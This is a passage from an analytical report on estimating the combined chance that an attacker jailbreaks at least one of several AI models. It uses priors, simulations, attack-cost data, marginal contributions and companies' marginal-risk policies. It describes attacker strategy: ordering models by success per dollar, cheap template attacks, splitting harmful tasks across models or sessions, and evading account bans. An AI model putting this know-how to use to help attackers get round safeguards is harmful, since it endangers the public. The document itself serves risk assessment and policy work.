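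The analyst can show how much the answer depends on the prior by trying several. Under independence, only the prior's average matters:

| Assumption about E | E's p_i | Chance of success on at least one of the five models, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | 38.9% |
| Typical of the group | 9% | 44% |
| As weak as D | 30% | 57% |

If a decision would differ between 44% and 57%, the analyst should report both and ask the red team to test E next.

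For a new version of a tested model, the old version is the natural source for a prior, but the analyst should treat the rate and the overlaps differently. In the study of identically trained models by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, repeating the safety training in a different order hardly changed which prompts worked. It had more effect on how often a model gave in, accounting for about 19% of the differences between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the choice of pretraining data. All three figures have wide margins of error. After new safety training alone, the analyst can keep the old overlaps with other models but should widen the range for the rate. After new pretraining, the analyst should widen the ranges for both. The eighteenfold difference between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on one family of attacks shows how wide the range for the rate may have to be.

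The red team needs new candidates to test whether a patch stops jailbreaks that the developer hasn't seen. Suppose D's developer learns of the seven universal jailbreaks and blocks them. If the red team reruns its 400 candidates, it will find no successes, but the rule of three doesn't apply, because the developer designed the patch to stop the seven that had worked.

### One interval for the four models

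A simulation can combine all these sources of uncertainty. The red team tested 400 candidates on each model and found no universal jailbreaks on A or B, two on C and seven on D. People have checked the successes, so the judge's errors are no longer a concern. Suppose, however, that the published counts don't show whether C's two jailbreaks are among D's seven. Each run of the simulation has five steps:

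1. Draw a rate per candidate for each model. If the red team found k universal jailbreaks, draw the rate from a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 + k and β = 99.5 + 400 − k. Feng and colleagues give the same rule for updating a Beta distribution with successes and failures. For an untested model, draw from the prior alone.
2. Draw one skill factor and multiply all the rates by it. Here it is 1 in half of the runs, when the attacker's candidates are as good as the red team's, and 2 in the other half, when they are twice as likely to work. Using the same factor for every model makes the errors shared.
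3. Draw a number v between 0 and 1 for the overlap. The rate at which a candidate works on at least one model is the highest of the four rates plus v times the sum of the other three. If v is 0, every jailbreak also works on the weakest model. If v is 1, no jailbreak works on more than one model.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one of the attacker's 20 candidates works, which is 1 − (1 − combined rate)^20.
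5. Record the result and start again.

After many thousands of runs, the average of the results is the best single estimate, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. The last row of the table uses a flat prior instead, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test.

| Assumptions | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's candidates as good as the red team's | 30% | 15% to 48% |
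| Attacker's candidates twice as good | 51% | 28% to 73% |
| Either, with equal chance | 41% | 17% to 70% |
| Either, with a flat prior | 51% | 24% to 81% |

The analyst would report 41%, with an interval of 17% to 70%. The earlier range of 30% to 43% was much narrower because it reflected only uncertainty about the overlap and took the four p_i values as exact. The prior reduces the winner's curse by pulling high rates towards the group, but it has the drawback Berman and colleagues describe. It lowers the estimate of D's p_i from 30% to about 26%, although D really is much weaker than the others.

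When only one assumption is changed at a time, the average ranges from 30% to 51% depending on the skill factor, from 41% to 51% depending on the prior, and from about 35% (v always 0) to 46% (v always 1) depending on the overlap. For these four models, hiring a stronger red team to attack D would therefore narrow the interval more than testing another few hundred candidates on A and B.

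## Allowing for the attacker's costs, detection and use of several models

The estimates so far for models A, B, C and D apply to an attacker who can afford to attack all four, whom nobody stops, and who uses each model separately. A tight budget or a ban would lower the chance of success. Using models together could raise it, even above the upper limit calculated from the separate rates.

### Why a price can be more useful than a rate

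Suppose one model answers a harmful request on the first attempt and another refuses nine times before answering. If the red team allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to argue that success rates don't show how hard the attacker had to work. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor.

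Prices are also easier to combine than rates. If it costs $100 to break model X and $10,000 to break model Y, an attacker who can use either needs at most $100. The price for a group of models is the lowest price among those that meet the capability threshold. Y's developer could raise the cost of breaking Y to $1 million without making this attacker's task harder.

In FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four commercial models, Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the 1,000 random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks they found at their 75% threshold. The average cost per jailbreak was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found 63 jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000, or roughly ten cents per attempt. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. Every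 candidate also failed against two older models from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

An average over 63 jailbreaks is an odd price for an attacker who needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
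| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The biology row is very different from the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The relevant figure is $14,200 for engineered viruses and $164 for bombs.

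Biology seems to be harder because developers worked on it first. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gives this explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and adds that the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry. The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 fits his account. Ten handmade candidates were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains got no better or got worse.

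### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The calculation multiplies four quantities:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

It assumes an attacker who limits testing by first trying each candidate jailbreak on eight goals and dropping it if it succeeds on fewer than half. The attacker then extends the test to 103 goals for the remaining candidates and stops at the first one that passes. A test of that size has about a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and about an 80% chance of correctly accepting one whose true rate is 85%.

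For example, suppose an attempt costs ten cents, 10% of candidates survive the first test and 2% pass both. The attacker makes 8 + 10% × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and tries about 50 candidates to find one that passes both, which costs $87.50. An attacker who skipped the first test would make 103 attempts per candidate and spend $515. In FAR.AI's data, skipping the first test raised the median cost across domains from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

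The correction for near-duplicates accounts for jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues measured the overlap between two candidates as the number of techniques both use divided by the number either uses, ignoring techniques that every candidate uses. If m successful candidates count equally and each pair has an overlap of r, the correction is 1 + (m − 1) × r. For ten successful candidates with no overlap, the correction is 1 and the cost stays at $87.50. If every pair has an overlap of a half, the correction is 5.5 and the cost rises to $481.

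This correction is debatable. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 16 tries on average, whether the 63 are near-copies or all different. Near-copies matter more when the attacker has a different collection of candidates, which might not include that idea. They also matter to the developer, who may be able to block all of them with one fix. So the corrected price is probably a better estimate for an attacker without FAR.AI's collection than for one who has it. The choice makes a real difference. FAR.AI's plain average for Grok in cyber was $24, compared with $206 after the correction and the longer tests.

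When no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then use the rule of three and assume that the search missed about three universal jailbreaks, which gives the $14,200 floor. The floor is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. It also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

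To use these prices in an estimate, the analyst has to turn them back into probabilities. If every dollar buys the same chance of success,

chance of success within a budget ≈ 1 − e^(−budget / average cost)

| Average cost of a universal jailbreak | Chance with $100 | Chance with $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $206 (Grok 4.5, cyber) | 38% | over 99.9% |
| $581 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber) | 16% | 97% |
| $14,200 or more (no jailbreak found) | at most 0.7% | at most 13% |

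An attacker whose budget equals the average cost of a success has a 63% chance of succeeding. Even if the average cost is above $14,000, an attacker with $2,000 could have up to a 13% chance, which is a lot if the harm would be catastrophic.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's prices cover API fees for an attacker who already has its tools. They exclude the red team's wages, which would probably exceed the fees. Gleave said that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, whereas a determined expert needs weeks for the best-defended closed ones. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks cost $12,000.

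The test also left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues judged these too expensive to run across so many candidates and goals, but note that they can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop working. The $14,200 floor therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. The omission matters less for Grok and Gemini, where fixed attacks were already cheap.

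A published jailbreak costs almost nothing to find. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model, which the leaderboard did not cover. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, the cost of breaking at least one model in the group is close to zero, whatever cost the leaderboard lists for Grok.

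Publishing a jailbreak can also quickly lower an attacker's costs, so the analyst should separate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of using it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which grades jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy.

### Attempts, hours and computing power

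Evaluators also measure effort in attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards, for 54 models. In chemistry, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average for Astra and 18 for Neon. Some goals are harder than others, so the true averages are higher.

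At ten cents each, 71 attempts cost about $7. FAR.AI's figure for an earlier OpenAI model is far higher, at $14,200, but it is for a reusable jailbreak that works on most of a domain, found with a different collection of attacks. Gray Swan counts single breaks, so the lower price is the relevant one for an attacker with one question.

Hours are a suitable measure of effort for attacks that depend on skilled people. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how long the UK AI Security Institute's specialists took to find universal jailbreaks. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Times in hours are easy to compare with the 80 hours allowed to the attacker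 on A, B, C and D, but a novice could need months to do what a specialist does in 7 hours.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computing power instead. They count the arithmetic operations used by the target model, by any model that helps the attacker and by the judge, then find how many it takes for an attack to succeed on half of the goals. They tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models. The results for the smallest and largest models in one Qwen family show why the type of attack matters:

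| Type of attack | Success rate within ten attempts, small → large model | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success, small → large model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internal calculations | 99% → 73% | 20 → 400 |
| A second model rewrites the request | 99% → 97% | 16 → 39 |
| Applies ready-made templates | 99% → 94% | 8 → 23 |

The larger model was 20 times as expensive to break with the first type of attack, but only 2.8 times as expensive with templates. An attacker who wants to save money will use templates, so the larger model is in practice only 2.8 times as expensive to break. The cost of breaking a model is the cost of the cheapest attack that works on it, and the cost for a group of models is that of the cheapest adequate model in it.

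Additional safety training had similarly uneven effects on another Qwen model. It raised the compute needed for the template attack from 21 to 25 trillion operations, but made the model easier to break using its internal calculations. On the safety-trained model, the compute needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between types of harm, and was lowest for cybercrime.

In these tests, computing power is a poor guide to what would deter an attacker. The attack that used the most took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 goals, or one to three minutes per goal. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and attackers who use commercial models pay for access rather than for computing operations. Measuring computing power is most useful for comparing attacks.

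### One budget and several models

Each p_i for A, B, C and D is calculated for an attacker who tries 20 candidate jailbreaks, the most they can develop in 80 hours. These probabilities can be combined only if the attacker can reuse the same candidates across models.

If the same 20 candidates can run on every model, an extra model costs little. A first test of 20 candidates on eight goals takes 160 attempts, or about $16 at ten cents each. But if every model needs its own candidates, the attacker has to divide the 80 hours among the models. Five candidates for each of the four would give only an 11% chance of success on at least one, while using all 20 on D would give 30%. The range of 30% to 43% therefore applies only if the attacker can reuse candidates. Otherwise, the right figure is 30%.

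Suppose next that the attacker has enough money for all four models and wants to spend as little of it as possible. Attacking model i costs c_i, and the results are independent. Attacking i and then j costs c_i + (1 − p_i) × c_j on average, because the attacker pays for j only if i fails. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that i should come first if p_i / c_i is greater than p_j / c_j. The attacker should start with the model that offers the highest chance of success per dollar, which may not be the weakest:

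| Model | Chance of success | Cost of a full attack | Chance per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | $200 | 50% |
| D | 30% | $1,000 | 30% |
| B | 2% | $200 | 10% |
| A | 1% | $500 | 2% |

In this order, the attacker spends about $1,535 on average. Starting with D costs $1,575, and reversing the order costs $1,804. The chance of succeeding on at least one model is 38.9% in all three cases, because the order changes only how soon the attacker can stop.

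With a strict spending limit, the same rule can leave the attacker with a much lower chance of success. An attacker with $1,000 who starts with C can no longer afford D. Attacking B and A as well would bring their total chance to about 13%, but spending everything on D would have given them 30%. An analyst who assumes a sensible attacker should check every affordable combination and use the one with the highest total chance.

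When models share weaknesses, each failed attack lowers the chance that the next will succeed. In the twenty-model example with a correlation of 0.2, the chance of success falls from 5% on the first model to 0.9% on the twentieth if the first nineteen attacks fail. If each attack costs $100, the first is worthwhile for an attacker who values success at more than $2,000, but the twentieth is worthwhile only above about $11,500. Many attackers would stop long before the twentieth model, so an estimate that assumes they try all twenty would overstate their chance of success.

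### Bans, detection and giving up

A ban by one company lowers the attacker's chance of success only on that company's models, so the analyst can include it in the p_i before combining them. Detection that ends the whole search, such as an arrest, affects every model the attacker hasn't yet tried.

Suppose each failed attack has the same chance of ending the search. If the results on different models are independent, the chance of success somewhere is:

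| Chance that a failed attack ends the search | Four models, weakest first | Four models, strongest first | Twenty models at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 64% |
| 5% | 38.3% | 34.1% | 45% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 21% |
| 50% | 33.9% | 7.7% | 10% |

Detection barely helps against an attacker who starts with D, because most of their chance comes from that first attack. It helps much more when the attacker has to try many similar models or doesn't know which one is weakest. (If the risk of detection differs between models, the attacker does best by dividing each model's chance of success by the chance that attacking it ends the search, through either success or detection, and starting with the highest result.)

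A ban has little effect if the attacker can easily come back. Gleave considers account bans weak at present because resellers make new accounts cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make accounts costly to replace without the need for identity checks. For example, 2,000 attempts at ten cents each cost $200. If the company bans each account after 20 attempts and the attacker loses a $50 deposit each time, the lost deposits add $5,000.

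Companies can also look for misuse across a user's whole history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found this promising against attackers who split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. It works less well if the company can't tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) found that when a service must keep the share of legitimate use it blocks small, such attackers become almost certain to succeed as they keep retrying. Spreading requests over several companies creates the same problem, unless the companies compare their records.

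### Whether real offenders switch models

The argument for a combined estimate depends on attackers moving to another model after a refusal. FAR.AI considers this likely in its announcement but gives no data on how often it happens. One company's records can show that a user stopped asking, but not whether that user then tried another company's model.

Known cases show that some offenders are persistent. Brown and colleagues describe an OpenAI threat report about people who used false identities to get remote jobs. They hid their locations and altered their voices to get round OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI closed dozens of accounts. Brown and colleagues guess that the group spread its requests over several accounts or regions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at Cambridge found that the terrorist group Boko Haram used language models to develop explosives, and that its cells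 trained one another in jailbreaking. That is good evidence that attackers share jailbreaks, which makes each one easier to use. Neither case shows an offender turning to another company's model after a refusal.

The analyst should therefore treat switching as an assumption and vary it. Giving up has the same effect on the calculation as getting caught, so the detection table also covers an attacker who gives up after 5%, 20% or 50% of failures. An attacker who picks one of the four models at random and never switches has a 10.8% chance of success, compared with 38.9% for one who tries them all. An attacker who knows that D is weakest and tries only D has a 30% chance.

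### Using models together

The sum of all the p_i is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success only if success means succeeding on at least one model alone, as the definition for A, B, C and D requires. If the attacker can combine help from several models, the chance could be higher than this sum.

The limit can fail when an attacker combines answers from different models. Suppose one jailbreak reliably gets C to answer 40 of the 72 goals, and another gets D to answer the remaining 32. Neither model answers the required 54, so p_i is zero for both and their sum is zero, even though the attacker has all 72 answers.

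Models can also help each other with a single task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired leading models of 2024, which were capable but refused harmful requests, with weaker open-weight models that refused less. The leading model handled difficult parts of a task that looked harmless, and the weaker model handled the easy but harmful part. Nobody had to jailbreak the leading model. One experiment used 300 tasks that called for working computer code with a deliberate security flaw:

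| Weaker model | Success alone | Success together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none of the tasks, so the sum of the separate rates is the middle column, and every pair exceeded it. Llama 2 70B gained far more than the others, and Mixtral gained only modestly, so 42.7% is the most striking result and not a typical one. GPT-4 judged the code, and a single model might have done better with more attempts, but neither problem is likely to explain a jump from 3.3% to 42.7%.

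Brown and colleagues tested this kind of attack on harder material. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 in biology that a safety-trained model refused and weaker models usually got wrong. The attacker answered 46% of these correctly by combining a weak Qwen model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 69% by combining it with OpenAI's o3. The Qwen model alone did little better than guessing. The best ordinary jailbreak scored 47% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57% on o3. Combined use beat every jailbreak on only two of the six leading models tested, so it is an alternative to jailbreaking rather than a clearly stronger attack. The questions were multiple-choice, and answering them is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

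Combining models depends partly on splitting a harmful task into pieces that get past each model's safeguards. Newer studies of AI agents have tested this on single models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that all seven agents tested completed harmful tasks more often when the tasks arrived in harmless-looking pieces. When agents still failed, it was usually because they couldn't do the work, not because a safeguard stopped them. *Magnet* (2026) found that splitting tasks between separate sessions raised success on some models but made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The effect depends on the model and the task, so an analyst can't apply one correction to every model.

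If an attacker can combine models, some models that can't succeed alone also belong on the list. A downloadable model below the capability threshold has a p_i of zero, so an analyst who considers models one at a time would reasonably leave it out. But in the 2024 experiments, models like that made the leading ones useful to the attacker. The success rate also tended to rise with the capability of both models, so better open-weight models may increase the risk from a closed model whose safeguards haven't changed.

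The simplest way to include combined use is to add each important combination to the list as if it were another model, with its own measured p_i. Four models have 11 combinations of two or more, but the red team can start by pairing each well-defended model with the most capable model that rarely refuses. Suppose one such pair gives the attacker a 15% chance. Adding it to A, B, C and D raises the upper limit from 43% to 58%, and the figure under independence from 38.9% to 48%.

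## Working out how much one model adds to the risk

To use the estimate in a decision, the analyst calculates it twice, once for the models as they are and once with the proposed change. The change could be a new release, a repaired safeguard or a rule for every company. When the change removes a whole model, the difference between the two results is that model's marginal contribution. It equals the chance that the attacker succeeds on that model and on no other.

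If the models are independent,

marginal contribution of model i = p_i × chance that every other model holds

In the four-model example, the chance that A, B and C all resist the attacker is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 87.3%. D therefore adds 30% × 87.3%, or 26.2 percentage points, to the attacker's chance of success, and removing D would lower that chance from 38.9% to 12.7%. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for C, 1.2 for B and 0.6 for A.

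A repair usually removes only part of a model's p_i. Each percentage point cut from D's p_i lowers the total by 0.87 points, and each point cut from A's lowers it by 0.62. These effects are roughly similar, but D's p_i can fall much further. Cutting it from 30% to 10% lowers the total from 38.9% to 21.4%, while reducing A's to zero lowers the total only to 38.3%.

Fixing one model can also make fixing another more valuable. Once the attacker's chance of success on D is down to 10%, C's contribution rises from 6.8 to 8.7 points, because C is more often the only model that fails. A company that neglects C's safeguards because D is so weak should recalculate when D improves.

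To find how much a new release adds to the risk, the analyst multiplies its p_i by the chance that the attacker fails on all the existing models. The untested model E, with a p_i of 9%, would add 9% × 61.1%, or 5.5 percentage points. If attackers could already download a capable model with a p_i of 95%, E would add only about 0.3 points, since they would rarely need E.

### How shared weaknesses change the contributions

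Dependence can affect a model's contribution much more than it affects the total. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success on C and a 30% chance on D. If the two are independent, the chance of success on at least one is 37%, so C adds 7 points. If attacks succeed on both 8% of the time, the combined chance is 32% and C adds only 2 points. Assuming independence would then overstate the total by about a sixth but C's contribution by a factor of 3.5. An analyst who wants to rank repairs may therefore need to measure how often attacks succeed on both models, even when the total is clear enough.

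The twenty-model example, with a p_i of 5% for every model, shows how far this can go:

| Correlation between any two models | Chance of success somewhere | Marginal contribution of each model | Sum of the twenty contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.9 points | 38 points |
| 0.2 (Beta-binomial) | 32% | 0.6 points | 12 points |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

When the correlation is 1, the same attacks work on all twenty models, and the attacker has a 5% chance of success. Every developer can correctly report that withdrawing its model would not change that chance, since only a change to all twenty models would lower it.

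When attack success rates differ between models, the weakest model can still add to the risk on its own. If every attack that works on A, B or C also works on D, removing any one of the first three doesn't change the total, but removing D lowers it from 30% to 10%.

A model's marginal contribution also depends on which other models are on the list. If D's company sold the same model under two names, removing either product would leave the other, so each would have a marginal contribution of zero. This is another reason to count such products as one model. When the rates are uncertain, each run of the simulation should calculate the total with and without the model, so that both figures use the same draws.

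### Dividing the shared risk

The marginal contributions of A, B, C and D add up to about 35 percentage points, but the total risk is 38.9%. The other 4 points are the chance that the attacker would succeed on two or more models. In those cases, removing one model would still leave another on which the attacker succeeds, so they don't count towards any model's marginal contribution.

A Shapley share is one way to divide this remainder. The analyst imagines adding the models one at a time, records how much each raises the total, and averages the results over every possible order (24 for four models). When the total is the chance of success on at least one model, the analyst can get the same shares without working through the orders, by splitting each successful case equally among the models on which the attacker would succeed. If an attack works on only C and D, each gets half.

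| Model | Points added if first | Points added if last | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| D | 30.0 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Sum, rounded | 43 | 35 | 39 |

The Shapley shares add up to the total, so they are suitable for dividing a bill. If the four companies had to pay $10 million for shared red-teaming in proportion to their shares, D's company would pay about $7.2 million, C's $2.2 million, B's $0.4 million and A's $0.2 million. When twenty models all fail on the same attacks, each has a share of 0.25 points, so no company can avoid paying on the grounds that the attacks would still work on the other nineteen.

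Shapley shares don't show how much a decision would reduce the risk. D's share is 28.1 points, but removing D would lower the total by 26.2. Splitting the shared cases equally is also a choice about fairness, and someone could reasonably argue that the company with the weakest safeguards should be held responsible for all of them.

### What companies' frameworks allow

A developer may use marginal contributions to argue that its own safeguards can be weaker if a rival already offers similar help without safeguards, but this use is controversial.

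Suppose a filter lowers A's p_i from 30% to 1%, but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 200,000 harmless biology questions that users send each day. With only the four models available, the filter lowers the attacker's chance of success from 56.8% to 38.9%, a reduction of 17.9 points. If attackers can also use an equally capable model with a p_i of 95%, the reduction shrinks to 0.9 points, while the filter still blocks 1,000 harmless questions a day.

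Three leading developers allow for some version of this argument in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle severe risks. In the section on marginal risk in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and provide evidence that they are.

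OpenAI was still applying this framework when it published *Path to Astra* in September 2026. It had announced a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, so the clause may change.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers rivals' models, among other factors, when deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable. For example, Google says the "marginal risk" from its own release is probably low "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". That passage doesn't require Google to stay ahead of the rival or to announce that it relied on the comparison. Google also acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant organisation provides similar protection.

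The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's systems pose relatively lower risks given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe its efforts to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a large absolute risk even when its own systems add little to it.

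Anthropic's previous policy committed it to making its own models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did, but the company now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Karnofsky (2026) notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Under the current policy, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons.

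Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's standards stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own work until it can.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to ensuring that "the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable". They also gather information about other models, for instance through market analyses. The most natural reading is that a company must judge the risk its own model poses, which is closer to p_i than to a marginal contribution. A company could argue that only the additional risk stems from its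 model. Under that reading, a 5% risk would count as zero in the example of twenty models with identical weaknesses.

Other parts of the code encourage comparison with well-protected models. Its introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside evaluation of a model already proven comparably safe. A comparison with an unprotected rival model wouldn't justify skipping it.

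OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, also focuses on the individual model. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk to that level.

### Whether a weak rival justifies weaker safeguards

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared, and Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded. The most obvious problem is that every developer can use the argument at once. Suppose the developers of A, B and C let their models' p_i rise to 27%, 28% and 29%. Each model is still better protected than D, but the attacker's chance of succeeding on at least one model rises from 38.9% to 74% if the models are independent.

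OpenAI's requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully should prevent this, because C's change alone would add 12.9 points. But if C's developer assumed that every attack on C also worked on D, it would calculate an increase of zero. So whether a company meets the requirement can depend on the overlap between models, which few companies have measured. A company that wants to use the clause should have to show the overlap by testing attacks on both complete products.

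Defenders of relative risk can reply that a company controls only its own models, and that one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem with the speed of AI development, where many at the leading companies see a possible need to slow down but no company can afford to do it alone. (OpenAI did pause part of its training for two weeks that summer, though because of risks in its own research and testing.)

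That reply is incomplete because companies watch one another. If one company weakens its safeguards, its model becomes part of the evidence that the next company uses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises this concern about Anthropic's new policy, which other companies might use as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep.

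The weak model may also improve or disappear. Suppose every attack that works on A, B or C also works on D. Repairing D would then cut the attacker's chance from 30% to 10%. If C's developer had let its p_i rise to 29%, the same repair would cut it only to 29%. C's safeguards therefore reduce the risk once D is repaired, even though they made no difference while D was weak.

This can happen quickly, as Grok's improvement in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5 showed. A company that had relaxed its biology safeguards because of the older Grok could have ended up with the weakest model. OpenAI's clause has no explicit trigger for restoring safeguards when the rival improves. A cautious company would set a trigger in advance and check that it could restore its safeguards within days.

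The objection is weaker when the rival model is one the attacker can download and run, because its developer can't recall it. Even then, the two models have to be compared on the same task and quality of help, since a leading model may be more capable than the unprotected one. The comparison should also cover an attacker who uses both, because they may need the stronger model for the difficult parts of a task.

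The best argument for relaxing strict safeguards is that they burden honest users even when they only send attackers to other models. A company that ignores this could block thousands of useful answers for almost no security. But switching models can take an attacker time and money and make detection more likely, so a small change in the total risk may understate the safeguards' benefit. A company can also reduce the burden on honest users without removing the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests.

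The case for relaxing a safeguard is strong when attackers can already download an equally capable model and the company has measured how much the safeguard burdens honest users. The case is weak when the rival model is closed and its developer could soon repair it.

### Matching the figure to the decision

Many decisions don't need an estimate for the whole group of models:

| Decision | Figure needed |
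|---|---|
| Whether a new version has better safeguards than the old one | That model's p_i for each version |
| Whether a company meets a fixed safety standard | That model's p_i |
| Whether to release a model | Its p_i and its marginal contribution |
| Which model a regulator should press a company to repair first | The fall in the total from each possible repair, and its cost |
| Whether to relax a safeguard because of a rival | The total now, if other companies do the same, and if the rival improves |
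| How much to spend on defences outside AI, such as screening orders for DNA | The total |
| How strict a standard for all companies should be | The total under each proposed standard |

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs both its p_i and its marginal contribution, because either figure can mislead on its own. A p_i of 30% would look equally bad whether the model offered a new kind of dangerous help or only matched a model that anyone could download. A small marginal contribution could hide that the model was as weak as all the others.

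Regulators need the total to choose a standard, but they can enforce that standard through each model's p_i. In the four-model example, capping p_i at 10% would require changing only D and would lower the total to 21.4%, while making A and B ten times safer would leave it at 37.2%. The cap needed for a given total also depends on the number of models. If the attacker's chance of succeeding on at least one model is to stay at 10%, four independent models with equal p_i could each have 2.6%, but twenty could have only 0.5% each. A standard that is strict enough today may therefore become too loose as companies release more models, even if every model meets it.

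The standard also has to apply to the weak models. The European Commission describes the safety chapter of its code as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls for security requirements for services that host and run other companies' models. If D's provider fell outside the rules, the attacker's chance of success would stay at 30% or more no matter how well the other three companies complied.

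## Publishing results that others can combine

A regulator setting a standard for all companies needs results from rival developers, and an analyst can combine those results only if each red team publishes enough detail. Most red teams publish one figure per model, in whatever unit suited their test.

### What current reports let a reader calculate

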